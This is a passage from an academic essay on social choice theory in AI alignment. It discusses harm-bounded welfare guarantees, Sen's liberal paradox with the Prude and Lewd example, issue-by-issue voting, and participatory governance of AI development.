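An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list the aggregation of diverse preferences among the field's unsolved problems.

### Protection from harm and control over one's own questions

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, come closer to protecting individuals. They measure a person's welfare by how much better the system's choices are for that person than random ones. Their "harm-bounded alignment" maximizes total welfare while keeping everyone at or above a chosen minimum, by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it.

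One study estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators over chatbot outputs. Standard RLHF and maximizing total welfare both left some people worse off than choosing outputs at random would have. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare prevented this, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose.

A minimum level of welfare is different from a right. If Lewd loses 6 points when the chatbot refuses to write an explicit story but gains 10 from its other answers, Lewd is still above a minimum of zero. The other answers compensate Lewd for losing a private choice that Sen's condition would have left to Lewd.

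In the same paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe voting by issues, which could represent rights more directly. Each question has its own voting rule, under which a vote for an answer must never count against it and a unanimous vote must prevail. They proved that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under any such system. They don't apply this to private matters, but one permitted rule is to follow a single person's vote. We could therefore let Prude settle every question about Prude's stories and Lewd settle every question about Lewd's.

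This system respects both rights, and neither person has a reason to lie. It doesn't contradict Sen's theorem, because it violates the Pareto condition across questions. Only Lewd gets an explicit story, although both people would prefer that only Prude got one. Wojtowicz and colleagues require only that the system choose what is best for everyone when they all have identical preferences, which is weaker than the Pareto condition.

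Someone still has to decide which questions each person may settle alone. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose collective decisions throughout the development of an AI system, from whether to build it to how it behaves in use. They discuss anonymity, unanimity, majority rule, the Pareto condition, fairness over time and the condition that nobody should lose by taking part. None of these gives a person the final say over a private matter. But they doubt that anonymity is always desirable, because a system may affect some people more than others. A right over a private matter would require such an exception to anonymity.

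They also suggest measuring how often a system violates a condition, since a complex system will rarely satisfy one perfectly. Developers could test rights this way. They would first have to agree on a list of private matters, and could then count how often the system goes against the preference of the person concerned when other people's preferences change.
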